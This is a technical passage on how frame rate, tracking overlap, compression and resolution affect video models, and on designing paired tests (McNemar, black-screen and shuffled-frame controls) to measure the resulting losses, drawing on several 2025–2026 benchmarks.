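Driving shows how frame rate and delay add up. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. Suppose its software brakes only after a pedestrian has appeared in three consecutive frames:

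| Frames per second | Longest wait for three frames | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 10 | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |
| 2 | 1.5 s | 21 m |

A processing delay of 0.2 seconds adds another 2.8 m at any frame rate. Going from 30 to 60 frames per second would save only 0.7 m, so reducing the delay is more useful at that point. At 2 frames per second, the frame rate is the bigger problem. The frame rate a driving system needs therefore depends on the car's speed, the number of frames its software waits for and the distance the car has left to stop.

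### Short events

Suppose an event lasts t seconds and can begin at any moment, and the model samples one frame every T seconds. If t is shorter than T, the chance that at least one sample falls within the event is:

chance = t ÷ T

A model that samples one frame per second has a one in five chance of catching a 0.2-second event. At two frames per second the chance is two in five, and at five the model catches every such event.

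Counting is much harder. If someone knocks on a door three times at irregular intervals and each knock is visible for 0.2 seconds, the chance of catching all three at one frame per second is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 per cent. Counts from sparse frames are therefore usually too low.

A single frame may also not be enough to identify an event. A picture of a hand on a half-open door doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing. The number of frames certain to fall within an event is its length multiplied by the sampling rate, rounded down, so guaranteeing three frames of a 0.2-second event requires at least 15 frames per second.

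Whether a low frame rate hides an event depends on how long evidence of it stays visible. If a person falls and stays on the ground for a minute, a model that samples one frame per second will see the person on the ground, though perhaps not the fall. If the person stumbles and recovers in 0.6 seconds, the model will miss the stumble 40% of the time.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) timed 609 events in 300 video clips for *Moment-Video*, a benchmark of questions about brief events. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 88 per cent lasted no more than a second. At one frame per second, the formula gives a 54 per cent chance of catching the median event. But two reviewers who inspected the frames that five models had received found visible evidence for only 42 to 44 per cent of the events. A frame from the right moment doesn't always show the event clearly. At eight frames per second, the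 share of events with visible evidence rose to between 90 and 97 per cent.

### Repeated motion

To show a repeated motion at its true speed, a model needs more than two samples per cycle. With fewer, the motion seems to have a different speed or direction. This is the aliasing that turned the fence bars into a coarser pattern, but in time instead of space. The apparent speed is the true speed minus the nearest whole multiple of the sampling rate. For a wheel with one marked spoke, sampled five times a second, this gives:

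| True turns per second | Apparent turns per second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 forwards |
| 2 | 2 forwards |
| 4 | 1 backwards |
| 5 | none |
| 6 | 1 forwards |

When a camera records a single-spoked wheel at five frames per second, a wheel turning four times per second makes four fifths of a turn between frames, which looks the same as one fifth of a turn backwards. At 2.5 turns per second, the spoke is on opposite sides in successive frames, so the video doesn't show which way the wheel is turning.

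If someone waves for help once a second and the model samples one frame per second, the arm is in the same position in every frame and seems not to move. If the person waves 1.1 times a second, the frames show one slow wave that takes ten seconds. Sampling more than two frames per wave would avoid this error for a smooth wave, but jerky movements need more because parts of them are faster than the cycle as a whole.

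### Following a person from frame to frame

A tracker gives each person a number and is meant to keep that number on the same person from frame to frame. A simple tracker compares the new boxes with the old ones and links those that overlap most. It can measure the overlap with IoU, which testers also use to score detectors.

In the example camera's view, a runner 40 m away who crosses the picture at 3 m/s moves 3 × 24 = 72 pixels per second. The runner's box is 12 pixels wide and moves 7.2 pixels between frames at 10 frames per second. Two successive boxes therefore overlap by 4.8 pixels and together cover a width of 19.2 pixels, so their IoU is 4.8 ÷ 19.2 = 0.25. The table also includes someone walking at 1.4 m/s.

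| Frames per second | Runner's movement per frame | Runner's IoU | Walker's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4 pixels | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 4.8 pixels | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 7.2 pixels | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 14.4 pixels | 0 | 0.28 |

SORT, a simple tracker from 2016 on which many later ones build, by default requires an IoU of at least 0.3. For a box of width w, the IoU stays above a threshold q as long as the movement per frame is no more than:

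w × (1 − q) ÷ (1 + q)

For the runner this is 12 × 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 6.5 pixels, so the tracker needs at least 72 ÷ 6.5, or about 11 frames per second. Distance from the camera makes no difference, because a closer runner has a wider box and moves more pixels in the same proportion. The required frame rate depends on how many body widths the runner covers per second, which is six here. A car 4.5 m long at 50 km/h covers only about three of its own lengths per second, so it is easier to track than the runner.

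Most trackers also predict motion. They estimate each person's speed from earlier frames, move the old box to where the person should be now, and compare the new boxes with that prediction. If the runner keeps a steady speed, the predicted box fits almost perfectly even at 5 frames per second.

The first estimate of speed is the difficult one. SORT assumes a newly detected person is standing still until it matches them to a second detection. At 10 frames per second, the runner's second box has an IoU of only 0.25 with the first, so SORT doesn't link them and can't estimate the runner's speed. It treats the runner as a new person in every frame, and a visitor count based on its output would be far too high.

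Prediction also fails when people change speed or direction. If the runner suddenly stops, the prediction is wrong by 2.4 pixels at 30 frames per second, and the IoU is still 0.67. At 5 frames per second it is wrong by 14.4 pixels, and the predicted and actual boxes no longer overlap. A dropped frame has a similar effect if the tracker assumes equal intervals between frames. At 10 frames per second, one missing frame leaves the runner 7.2 pixels ahead of the prediction and lowers the IoU to 0.25. A tracker that uses the frames' timestamps avoids this error.

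The worst tracking errors look like good matches. Suppose parcels lie 0.6 m apart on a conveyor belt that moves at 3 m/s. At 5 frames per second, each parcel moves exactly 0.6 m between frames, to where the parcel ahead of it was. A tracker that matches by overlap therefore pairs every parcel perfectly with the wrong one, and its output shows a stationary belt.

Some trackers compare appearance as well as position, which can link a person across a longer gap. This is likely to help less with distant people, since a figure 12 pixels wide has little detail to compare. Poor light reduces that detail further. If the example camera drops to 15 frames per second at night and exposes each frame for the full interval, the runner smears over almost 5 pixels, 40 per cent of the box's width.

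### Action recognition with altered timing

Researchers long tested action recognition mainly on short clips with one label each. *Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) tested six action recognition models on four datasets with 90 kinds of damage. Some of these altered the timing by changing the sampling rate, freezing frames or shuffling them. The models were robust to changes in timing on three of the datasets, including Kinetics and UCF101, but not on Something-Something, a collection of clips in which people handle everyday objects.

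The datasets' labels probably explain the difference. A single frame of a swimming pool is often enough to recognise swimming, but it takes at least two frames to tell whether someone is pushing a cup to the left or to the right. Lying down and falling down may look the same in any one frame, so the operator who wants to detect falls with a Kinetics model can't assume that a good Kinetics score at a low frame rate means the model will detect falls at that rate.

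Motion can also appear too fast or too slow to a model that runs at a different frame rate from the one it was trained on. Action-recognition models commonly take a fixed number of frames at a fixed spacing. For example, a model might be trained on clips of 16 frames, taking every second frame from video at 30 frames per second, so that each clip covers about a second. If the camera switches to 15 frames per second at night and the software still takes every second frame, each clip covers about two seconds and everyone appears to move twice as fast. A person walking at 1.4 m/s looks like someone jogging at 2.8 m/s, and a person who sits down might seem to fall.

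Selecting frames by their timestamps solves this, as long as the camera delivers enough of them. At 15 frames per second, the software can take every frame and get the same spacing as in training. At 5 frames per second, the software would have to repeat frames, and the model would receive jerky motion it wasn't trained on.

### Video language models at higher frame rates

*Moment-Video* tests whether video language models can use brief events to answer questions. It contains 1,000 questions about 1,000 clips with a median length of eight seconds. A typical question asks how many times a certain volleyball player hit the ball. Most questions require a free-form answer. On multiple-choice questions, a model must pick the right option each time the options are reordered, so guessing adds little to its score.

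Most of the 34 models received one frame per second. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, using its own default video processing, did best, with 39.6 per cent of its answers correct. People answered 84 per cent of a sample of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues then ran four of the models at higher frame rates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
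|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

The two Gemini models gained about ten points between one and five frames per second, but showed no clear gain at higher rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 38.3 to 36.3 is a difference of 20 questions and could be chance. The Qwen models gained much less.

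The Qwen results are less informative at the highest frame rates because these models received at most 128 frames per clip. A clip reached that limit after 16 seconds at eight frames per second, and after eight seconds at 16 frames per second. Clips longer than 16 seconds therefore produced the same number of frames at both settings. A three-minute clip, for example, got about 0.7 frames per second at either setting. At one frame per second the limit was 64 frames, so the first increase in frame rate also changed the limit for some clips.

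A comparison on short clips that stayed below the limits at both rates avoids this problem, and it shows that a higher frame rate helps only some models. When the rate increased from one to eight frames per second, GPT-5.4's score rose from 17.1 to 31.8 per cent, Qwen3.6-27B's from 24.5 to 32.0 and Gemma-4-31B's from 19.0 to 25.0. Qwen3.5-27B's score hardly changed, and InternVL3.5-30B's fell from 21.5 to 19.0.

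The supplier's video processing can matter just as much. When Seed-2.0-Pro received at most 64 frames at one per second, its score fell from 39.6 to 24.0 per cent, below the scores of the two smaller models in its family. An operator who chooses a model from a published ranking should check that the ranking used the same video input as the planned system.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 pairs of videos. The videos in each pair show the same people, objects and background, and differ only in what happens over time. For example, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. The model answers the same two questions about each video, and the correct answer to each question differs between the videos. A model gets credit for a pair only if all four answers are right. Random guessing therefore scores 6.3 per cent, and people scored 98.2 per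 cent.

| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8 | 35.0 | 26.5 |

All four models did best at five frames per second. With 600 items, the drops from five to ten frames per second are too large to be chance for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, but not for GPT-5 and Molmo2. GPT-5's scores vary a little for no obvious reason. It scored 49.2 per cent with eight frames per video and 46.3 per cent at one frame per second, although the two settings give it about the same number of frames because the videos average 8.5 seconds.

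Low sampling rates are a particular problem for facial expressions. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) point out that micro-expressions, which are often involuntary, last only 0.25 to 0.5 seconds. A model that samples one frame per second would miss between half and three quarters of them. Agarwal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and a specialised model, EmotionQwen, on clips showing 11 emotions, at rates from 1 to 25 frames per second. Both models improved up to five frames per second and then declined, eventually scoring lower than they had at one frame per second.

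### Why more frames stop helping

The simplest explanation for poor scores is that the frames don't contain the evidence. *Moment-Video* tests this best, because reviewers judged whether the sampled frames were enough to answer each of 300 questions. The last three columns are in per cent.

| Model | Questions with enough evidence, 1 frame per second | The same, 8 frames per second | All answers correct at 1 | All answers correct at 8 | Correct at 8, where evidence was enough |
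|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 253 | 22.3 | 32.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69 | 291 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69 | 291 | 26.0 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69 | 278 | 20.3 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 69 | 278 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 21.2 |

At one frame per second, the frames contained enough evidence to answer fewer than a quarter of the questions. Supplying the missing evidence raised the number of answerable questions for Qwen3.6-27B from 69 to 291, but its score rose by only six points. The model still got more than two thirds of the answerable questions wrong.

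The reviewers may have been too generous because they knew the correct answers when they judged the frames. Someone who knows that a player hit the ball four times will find the fourth hit more easily. But this probably doesn't explain most of the errors, given how well people did on the full clips.

A model can do worse when it sees some of the events it needs than when it sees none. At one frame per second, GPT-5.4 answered 23 per cent of the questions correctly when the frames showed none of the necessary events, but only 12 per cent when they showed some. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap may have other causes. But it would make sense for partial evidence to mislead a model on counting questions, since a model that receives two of four hits has good reason to answer "two".

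Too many tokens could explain why scores fall again at high frame rates. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that nearly identical frames draw the model's attention away from the few that matter. If so, even fairly short inputs must be enough to distract it. An 8.5-second *TimeBlind* video at ten frames per second has 85 frames, or about 22,000 tokens at Gemini's default of 258 per frame. A model built for long videos can accept far more than that. Mukherjee, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) note in *LazySloth* that an hour of video at one frame per second produces hundreds of thousands of tokens.

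Smaller frames would produce the same rise and fall. Software that limits the total number of pixels has to shrink each frame as the number of frames grows, and a slight movement at the corner of a mouth would soon disappear. Unfamiliar spacing between frames could also explain the pattern, if the model had trained mostly on one or two frames per second. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to raise the frame rate while keeping frame size fixed, and repeat the test with a model trained at the higher rate.

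To reduce the number of visual tokens, Agarwal and colleagues had the model describe four extra frames from each one-second gap, then gave it these descriptions together with the original frames. Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score rose from 0.245 to 0.273 on the 11 emotions and from 0.455 to 0.482 on a second dataset with seven. But the method uses about five frames per second, which was also the model's best frame rate without it, so some of the gain over one frame per second may come from the extra frames rather than from turning them into text.

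A third explanation is that models make poor use of motion and order. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces an extreme test of this called SpookyBench, which uses videos of random black and white dots. The dots inside a hidden word or shape move one way and those outside it move the other way. Any single frame is noise, but people recognised 98 per cent of the hidden contents in the moving videos, while all the models tested scored zero.

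The frame rate made a big difference to people. Three participants watched 120 of the videos at five rates, and the researchers ran four models at rates over the same range.

| | 1 frame per second | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Each of the four models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A low frame rate removed the evidence people needed, but the models failed even at 30 frames per second, when that evidence was present. Upadhyay and colleagues then used a conventional program to calculate where the direction of motion changed and drew these boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0 to 59 per cent, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 52 per cent. The models could recognise the shapes once another program had found the motion, except in videos of moving scenes, where both stayed below 4 per cent.

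Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from reading such patterns. Two models trained on 400 of the videos still scored zero, which supports this, but 400 videos is very little training. Resizing may also have blended the finest dots, which are one pixel wide, before some models received them. The frame-rate test used GPT-4o and three small Qwen models, all now old. Ordinary footage contains far more useful detail in each frame, so the zero scores are weak evidence of how often a model will miss a person falling.

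Other tests show that models use frame order when a task requires it. Shuffling the frames hardly affected the vision-language models' emotion scores, but it cut GPT-5's score on *TimeBlind* from 46.3 to 3.0 per cent. Emotion is often visible in a single frame, but telling whether a door is opening or closing requires several frames in order. The models seem to lack precision, however. In *TimeBlind*, GPT-5 scored 58 per cent on items about what happened and 32 per cent on those about how it happened, such as how fast, how forcefully or how often.

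More reasoning can partly make up for a low frame rate. On a sample of the *TimeBlind* items at one frame per second, the version of Qwen3-VL-235B that reasons before answering scored 36.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the ordinary version. This difference of 10.5 percentage points is about as much as the ordinary version gained from five times as many frames. The sparse frames evidently contained information that the ordinary version had not used.

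Models also have trouble finding the right moment. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to give the start and end of each relevant event. The models received at least one frame from about 97 per cent of the events, but their average F1 score was below 0.15. When a model located all the events for a question, its accuracy was 13 to 16 points higher than on the other questions.

Selecting frames automatically does not yet reliably solve this problem. *Moment-Video* tested two methods that pick the frames most relevant to the question, and neither consistently beat evenly spaced frames. One reduced the number of events covered from 582 to 567 out of 609. Mukherjee and colleagues had more success with long videos. Their method describes a video in broad sections and then looks more closely at the most promising one. On one benchmark, it raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 45.7 to 61.4 per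 cent, but Gemma-4-31B's only from 65.8 to 66.5. The method starts from one frame per second, so it can't find a 0.2-second event that falls between two frames.

Based on these results, the first problem to fix at one frame per second is missing evidence, because a model can't use what it never received. From about five frames per second, how the model uses the frames seems to limit performance more. That figure comes from a handful of models and mostly short clips, so it isn't a general optimum. Even at five frames per second, a 0.1-second event would fall between frames half the time.

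### Choosing rates for the example camera

To choose a frame rate, the operator can start from the shortest event that matters. If the model needs three frames of a stumble that lasts 0.6 seconds, it has to sample at least five frames per second. Tracking runners by overlap requires at least 11 frames per second. The example camera meets both requirements at 30 frames per second by day and 15 at night, but a night setting of 10 would be too slow for the tracker.

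At five frames per second and 258 tokens per frame, an hour of video takes a video language model 4.6 million tokens to process. To reduce this, a small detector and tracker could run on every frame and pass the model only the ten seconds around a suspicious movement, which is 50 frames or 12,900 tokens. The system would then miss any event that the detector missed.

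## Designing a test that shows the loss

An operator has to run the same model on good and impaired versions of the same footage to measure how much performance is lost. Published benchmarks are a poor substitute because scores on most of them barely change with picture quality. *Video-Index* (2026), which assesses existing video benchmarks, ran Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 items from each. Raising the shorter side of the picture from 168 pixels to whichever size worked best improved the score by a median of 3.0 per cent, and raising the sampling rate from 0.25 to 2 frames per second improved it by 2.1 per cent.

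### Matched versions of the same footage

The test footage should come from the real camera in its real position and cover the same range of conditions as the audit sample. If the camera can send two streams at once, the tester should record the normal stream and another at the highest available quality. The tester then uses the high-quality recording as the reference and makes the impaired versions from it. If the reference is already heavily compressed, the measured performance gap will be too small.

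People should label the reference video, because on an impaired version they would miss some of the same faint figures that the model misses. The labels apply to every other version if the frames match in time and the boxes are scaled to the new picture size. The model's own output on good video, which Aqqa and colleagues used, is no substitute for human labels.

The test items also need to be independent. Someone who stands still for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, but a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so the 300 frames provide little more information than one. A better test uses one or two frames from each event and includes events with different people, on different days and in different weather.

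### One impairment at a time, then together

Suppose the model behind the example camera normally receives pictures 640 pixels wide at five frames per second, but can also accept larger pictures and more frames. The tester could then compare these versions:

| Version | Compression | Picture width at the model | Frames per second at the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | CRF 18 | 1920 | 30 |
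| Compression only | 4 Mbit/s | 1920 | 30 |
| Low resolution only | CRF 18 | 640 | 30 |
| Low frame rate only | CRF 18 | 1920 | 5 |
| All three | 4 Mbit/s | 640 | 5 |
| Normal stream | As delivered | 640 | 5 |

The last row checks whether the artificial versions are realistic. This matters most for distant people, since shrunken pictures can be easier for the model than pictures of people who are actually far away.

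Testing each impairment alone shows which ones are worth fixing. *HiLWS* (2025), a system for assessing neurological patients from home videos, tested several video properties this way. With pictures 240 pixels high, it located 90 per cent of body points correctly, but at 10 frames per second it located only 61 per cent. Its error in recognising events was 0.16 at the low resolution and 0.45 when the patient filled a much smaller part of the frame. For this system, moving the camera closer would probably help more than buying one with higher resolution.

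Impairments can also interact. If a model loses 2 points from compression alone, 4 from low resolution alone and 11 from the two together, then 5 of the 11 points come from the interaction. The combined loss can instead be smaller than the sum of the separate losses, for example when shrinking the picture averages out some of the compression damage.

The combined version has to apply its steps in the same order as the real chain. If the tester removes frames before encoding at a fixed bitrate, each remaining frame gets more data. Cutting the frame rate from 30 to 5 frames per second this way would raise the example camera's 0.064 bits per pixel to 0.39 and hide most of the compression loss.

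Jiang and colleagues tested their detector of AI-generated video the same way, applying JPEG compression and shrinking separately and then together. The effect was marginal in every case.

Pegia, Stefanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Plateau in Text-to-Video Retrieval*, tested three systems that find film clips from a written description. They first lowered only the frame rate, to 10 and then 3 frames per second. In a second experiment, they lowered the resolution and raised the CRF together, up to CRF 35. In both, the right clip came first about as often as before, but it appeared slightly less often among the first 10 or 50 results. The second experiment can't show how much of its drop came from lower resolution and how much from heavier compression.

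Comparing the two experiments at 3 frames per second shows the combined effect of low resolution and compression, but not the effect of each, because they always changed together. Separating the effects would take two more versions at 3 frames per second, one with only the resolution lowered and one with only the CRF raised. Pegia and colleagues say they chose the settings they tested as practical combinations, not as tests of single factors.

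They also report shorter training times at the lower settings, so they apparently trained the systems on the impaired video. Their small losses may therefore not apply to a system trained on good video.

### How many items the test needs

Since every version contains the same items, the tester can compare the answers item by item. Items that the model gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, reveal nothing about the difference. McNemar's test uses only the rest:

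z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right. If impairment made no difference, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time.

The number of items needed depends on d, the drop in accuracy that the test must be able to detect, and p, the share of items whose correctness changes in either direction. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop (80 per cent power), the formula is:

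items = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² ÷ d²

Take a drop of 3 points when 10 per cent of the answers change. This means that 6.5 per cent go from right to wrong and 3.5 per cent from wrong to right. The formula gives (0.620 + 0.264)² ÷ 0.0009, or about 870 items. Other cases need these numbers:

| Drop to detect | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
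| 3 points | 430 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 630 |

A trial run on about 200 items gives a rough estimate of how many answers change. Pairing good and impaired versions of the same footage saves a lot of labelling. With different footage for each version, detecting a fall from 61 to 58 per cent would take about 4,200 items in each set.

For a detector, the paired item can be a labelled person, whom the model either finds or misses. False alarms need a separate count. mAP does not score each item as right or wrong, so the tester can instead draw clips at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference in mAP, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of those differences give a confidence interval.

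The operator should fix the pass mark before seeing any results, because it is tempting afterwards to accept whatever loss the test found. A useful pass mark sets both a minimum detection rate and a maximum loss, such as "the model finds at least 90 per cent of people within 40 m, and impairment lowers that rate by less than 3 percentage points". The minimum is necessary because a model that already performs poorly on good video may get only slightly worse on impaired video.

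For a pass on the second part, the whole confidence interval should lie below a 3-point loss. A small test can easily miss a large loss, so a result that is "not statistically significant" is not enough. If the true net loss is zero but 10 per cent of answers change, about 870 items again give an 80 per cent chance of passing.

### When gains cancel losses

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, tested video language models on 600 multiple-choice questions from the Video-MME benchmark. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 61.1 per cent correctly on the original videos and 60.2 per cent after H.264 compression at CRF 38. But the answer to 10 to 13 per cent of the questions changed under at least one compression setting.

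| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32 | 27 | −5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 28 | 25 | −3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 25 | 28 | +3 |

For Qwen2-VL-7B, z is 5 ÷ √59, or 0.65, so the loss could easily be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the model would fail a 3-point pass mark even though its measured loss was less than one point.

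Lee describes the apparent robustness as an illusion. That is a fair warning to an operator who acts on individual answers, because about one in ten changed between right and wrong. These changes are weaker evidence that compression removed detail the model needed. A model that scores two options almost equally may switch between them after any small change to the picture, and such switches would go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, as they did here. A tester can measure how often this happens by re-encoding the reference at almost the same quality and counting the answers that change. Only changes beyond that number point to an effect of stronger compression.

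The result also depends on the benchmark. On MVBench, the same model fell from 67.0 to 62.2 per cent at CRF 38, but part of this drop came from decoding failures rather than picture quality. For one of the nine kinds of question, 30 of the 50 compressed videos failed to decode, and Lee left those questions out of the compressed score but not the original one. This kind of question was easier than average, so leaving most of it out lowered the compressed score. Over the other eight kinds, the average loss was about 3.5 points. If a video fails to decode, the tester should remove that item from both scores and report the failure separately.

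Lee's study is a single-author preprint and is inconsistent in places. Lee writes that temporal reasoning questions barely depend on the video, but their values in the main table are nearly the same as those for action reasoning questions, so these figures need checking before use. Lee also writes that about 10 per cent of answers changed in each direction, but the counts above come to about 5 per cent.

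### Black screens, single frames and shuffled frames

Impairment can't lower the score on a question that the model answers without looking. If only 5 per cent of the test clips show a fall, a model that always answers "no fall" scores 95 per cent on any video, however bad. Lee used three controls to find out how much a score depends on the video:

- **Black screen.** Black pictures replace all the frames, while the question and options stay the same. The model can then use only the wording of the question, general knowledge and guessing.
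- **Single frame.** One randomly chosen frame fills the whole clip. Any improvement over the black screen comes from what a still picture shows.
- **Shuffled frames.** The model gets all the usual frames in random order. An improvement over the single frame comes from seeing more of the video, and any further improvement with the original order comes from the sequence of events.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Video-MME. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

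| Model | Black screen | Single frame | Shuffled | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 63.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 |

LLaVA-Video-7B could answer more than a third of the test's questions from a black screen, and putting the frames in the right order added only one point. The test could show a loss of detail, but it would be almost useless for detecting whether a low frame rate hides the direction of a movement.

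Lee concludes that no current model uses the order of frames at the rate tested, but that rate was one frame every four seconds, too slow to show the order of events within a brief action. GPT-5's performance on *TimeBlind* collapsed when the frames were shuffled, which is also evidence against Lee's conclusion. Lee also tried rates up to 24 frames per second and found little effect, but the published sampling code stops at 32 frames per video. If the same limit applied in that experiment, any video longer than about a minute would have produced 32 frames at every rate.

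*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses a similar control for still pictures. The paper subtracts each model's score without any picture from its normal score and calls the difference visual gain. Visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench, a test of general picture understanding, and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a test of expert reasoning. A 3-point drop would be 6 per cent of the average visual gain on MMBench and 25 per cent on MMMU-Pro.

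When pictures add so little to a model's score, the results can be absurd. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5 per cent on the unaltered MMMU-Pro pictures, only 7.1 points more than without pictures. In 74 per cent of the altered settings, it scored higher than on the originals. So many different kinds of damage are unlikely to have helped. Every comparison used the same score on the originals as its baseline, so an unlucky result there would be enough to explain most of the apparent improvements.

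### Choosing how strong the impairments should be

*VLM-RobustBench* suggests that it is unsafe to save time by testing only the version that looks worst. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models on pictures altered in 49 ways, including blur, noise, weather, compression and changes of size. They applied 42 of the alterations at three strengths, which gave 133 settings in total.

The weakest setting of "glass blur", which distorts a picture as frosted glass would, lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points. JPEG compression at quality 20 looks much worse, but it lowered scores by only 0.3 points for Qwen models and 0.6 for InternVL models. Shrinking pictures to 15 per cent of their width and height lowered scores by 4.9 points for Qwen models and 9.7 for InternVL models. The conference version of *VLM-RobustBench*, which covers 15 models including GPT-5.4-mini, again finds that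 how severe a distortion looks is a poor predictor of how difficult it is for models.

A stronger setting of the same alteration sometimes did less harm. This happened at least once in 30 per cent of the combinations of model and alteration on MMBench and in 56 per cent on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals are probably chance, because the samples contained only 869 and 532 questions and a difference of one question counted as a reversal. Glass blur is an exception, since its effect on the Qwen models fell steadily from 7.0 to 4.1 points as the strength increased. Its stronger settings increase only the smoothing, which may hide the jagged edges that glass blur creates.

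The experimenters chose the labels "low" and "high", which don't mean the same for blur as for compression. A tester should use values from the deployed system, such as the bitrate or the height of a person in pixels, and also test one step above and below them. The range should include high-quality settings too, because the first small loss of quality may matter.

Someone should also look at the altered pictures before running the test. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the most harmful alteration was enlarging pictures by a factor of six, which lowered scores by 26 to 34 points. Enlarging keeps all the detail, and it helped in Shi's experiment with small text. The loss could be explained if the software cropped the enlarged pictures back to their original size, cutting off most of the scene, but the paper lists only the scale and the word "interpolation".

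Counting changed answers in both directions also helps to distinguish damage from chance here. At the highest strength, the alterations changed an average of 6.3 per cent of MMBench answers from right to wrong and 1.8 per cent from wrong to right. That is much more lopsided than Lee's result for compression, so most of the loss is probably real.

### Results by object size, scene and content

An overall score mostly describes the commonest kind of item. The following invented results are for 1,000 people in the example camera's view:

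| Height of the person at the model | People | Found in the reference | Found in the impaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 pixels | 800 | 95% | 94% |
| Under 50 pixels | 200 | 60% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 88% | 83.2% |

The overall loss is 4.8 points, but the loss for distant people is 20 points, and they may be the reason the camera was installed. The tester should assign people to size groups by their height in the reference, scaled to the model's normal input. If the groups were based on the detector's output, the table would leave out the people it missed.

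The same applies to day and night, rain, fast movement and crowded scenes. Each group with its own pass mark also needs enough items, so it is best to choose a few important groups in advance. With twenty comparisons at the 5 per cent level, one on average would look significant by chance even if impairment had no effect.

For systems that read text, the kind of document matters too. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) present OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions that require a model to read a picture and reason about its contents. They tested 18 systems with five alterations, including motion blur and snow, at three strengths. For each system, they divided the lowest of the 15 scores by the score on clean pictures. The average ratio was 0.826 for documents, receipts and similar text, but only 0.676 for charts, tables and geometry. At those ratios, a system that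 scored 80 per cent on clean pictures would fall to 66 per cent at worst on the first group and 54 per cent on the second. One misread digit or misplaced line can make an answer about a chart wrong, while in ordinary text the surrounding words often help the model work out a word it can't read clearly.

Models that were more accurate on clean pictures were not always more robust. Models that reason before answering had the highest clean scores, but on charts, tables and geometry one of them kept only 58 per cent of its score in the worst case. The model with the best clean score may therefore not be the best one for a poor camera.

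OCR-Robust is less useful for estimating the loss from a particular camera. Cheng and colleagues chose alterations that showed clear differences between models, and they say they weren't trying to simulate real conditions. They left out pixelation, the most harmful of the 18 alterations in their trial run, because it made the text unreadable. Compression wasn't among the candidates. A distant camera can make text unreadable in much the same way as pixelation, and an operator's test has to include such pictures if the system will receive them.

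### Checking whether confidence falls with accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the system reports low confidence in it. The tester should therefore record the model's average confidence as well as its accuracy for every version of the footage. If accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent while average confidence falls only from 0.92 to 0.90, the model has become badly overconfident, and its output does not reveal the drop in accuracy.

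The tester should also calculate the AUC, here the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors.

How well a confidence figure detects errors depends heavily on its source. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on pictures with six realistic kinds of damage. The confidence that the models stated in words or numbers detected errors no better than chance, while the probabilities they assigned to their own output tokens detected errors almost perfectly.

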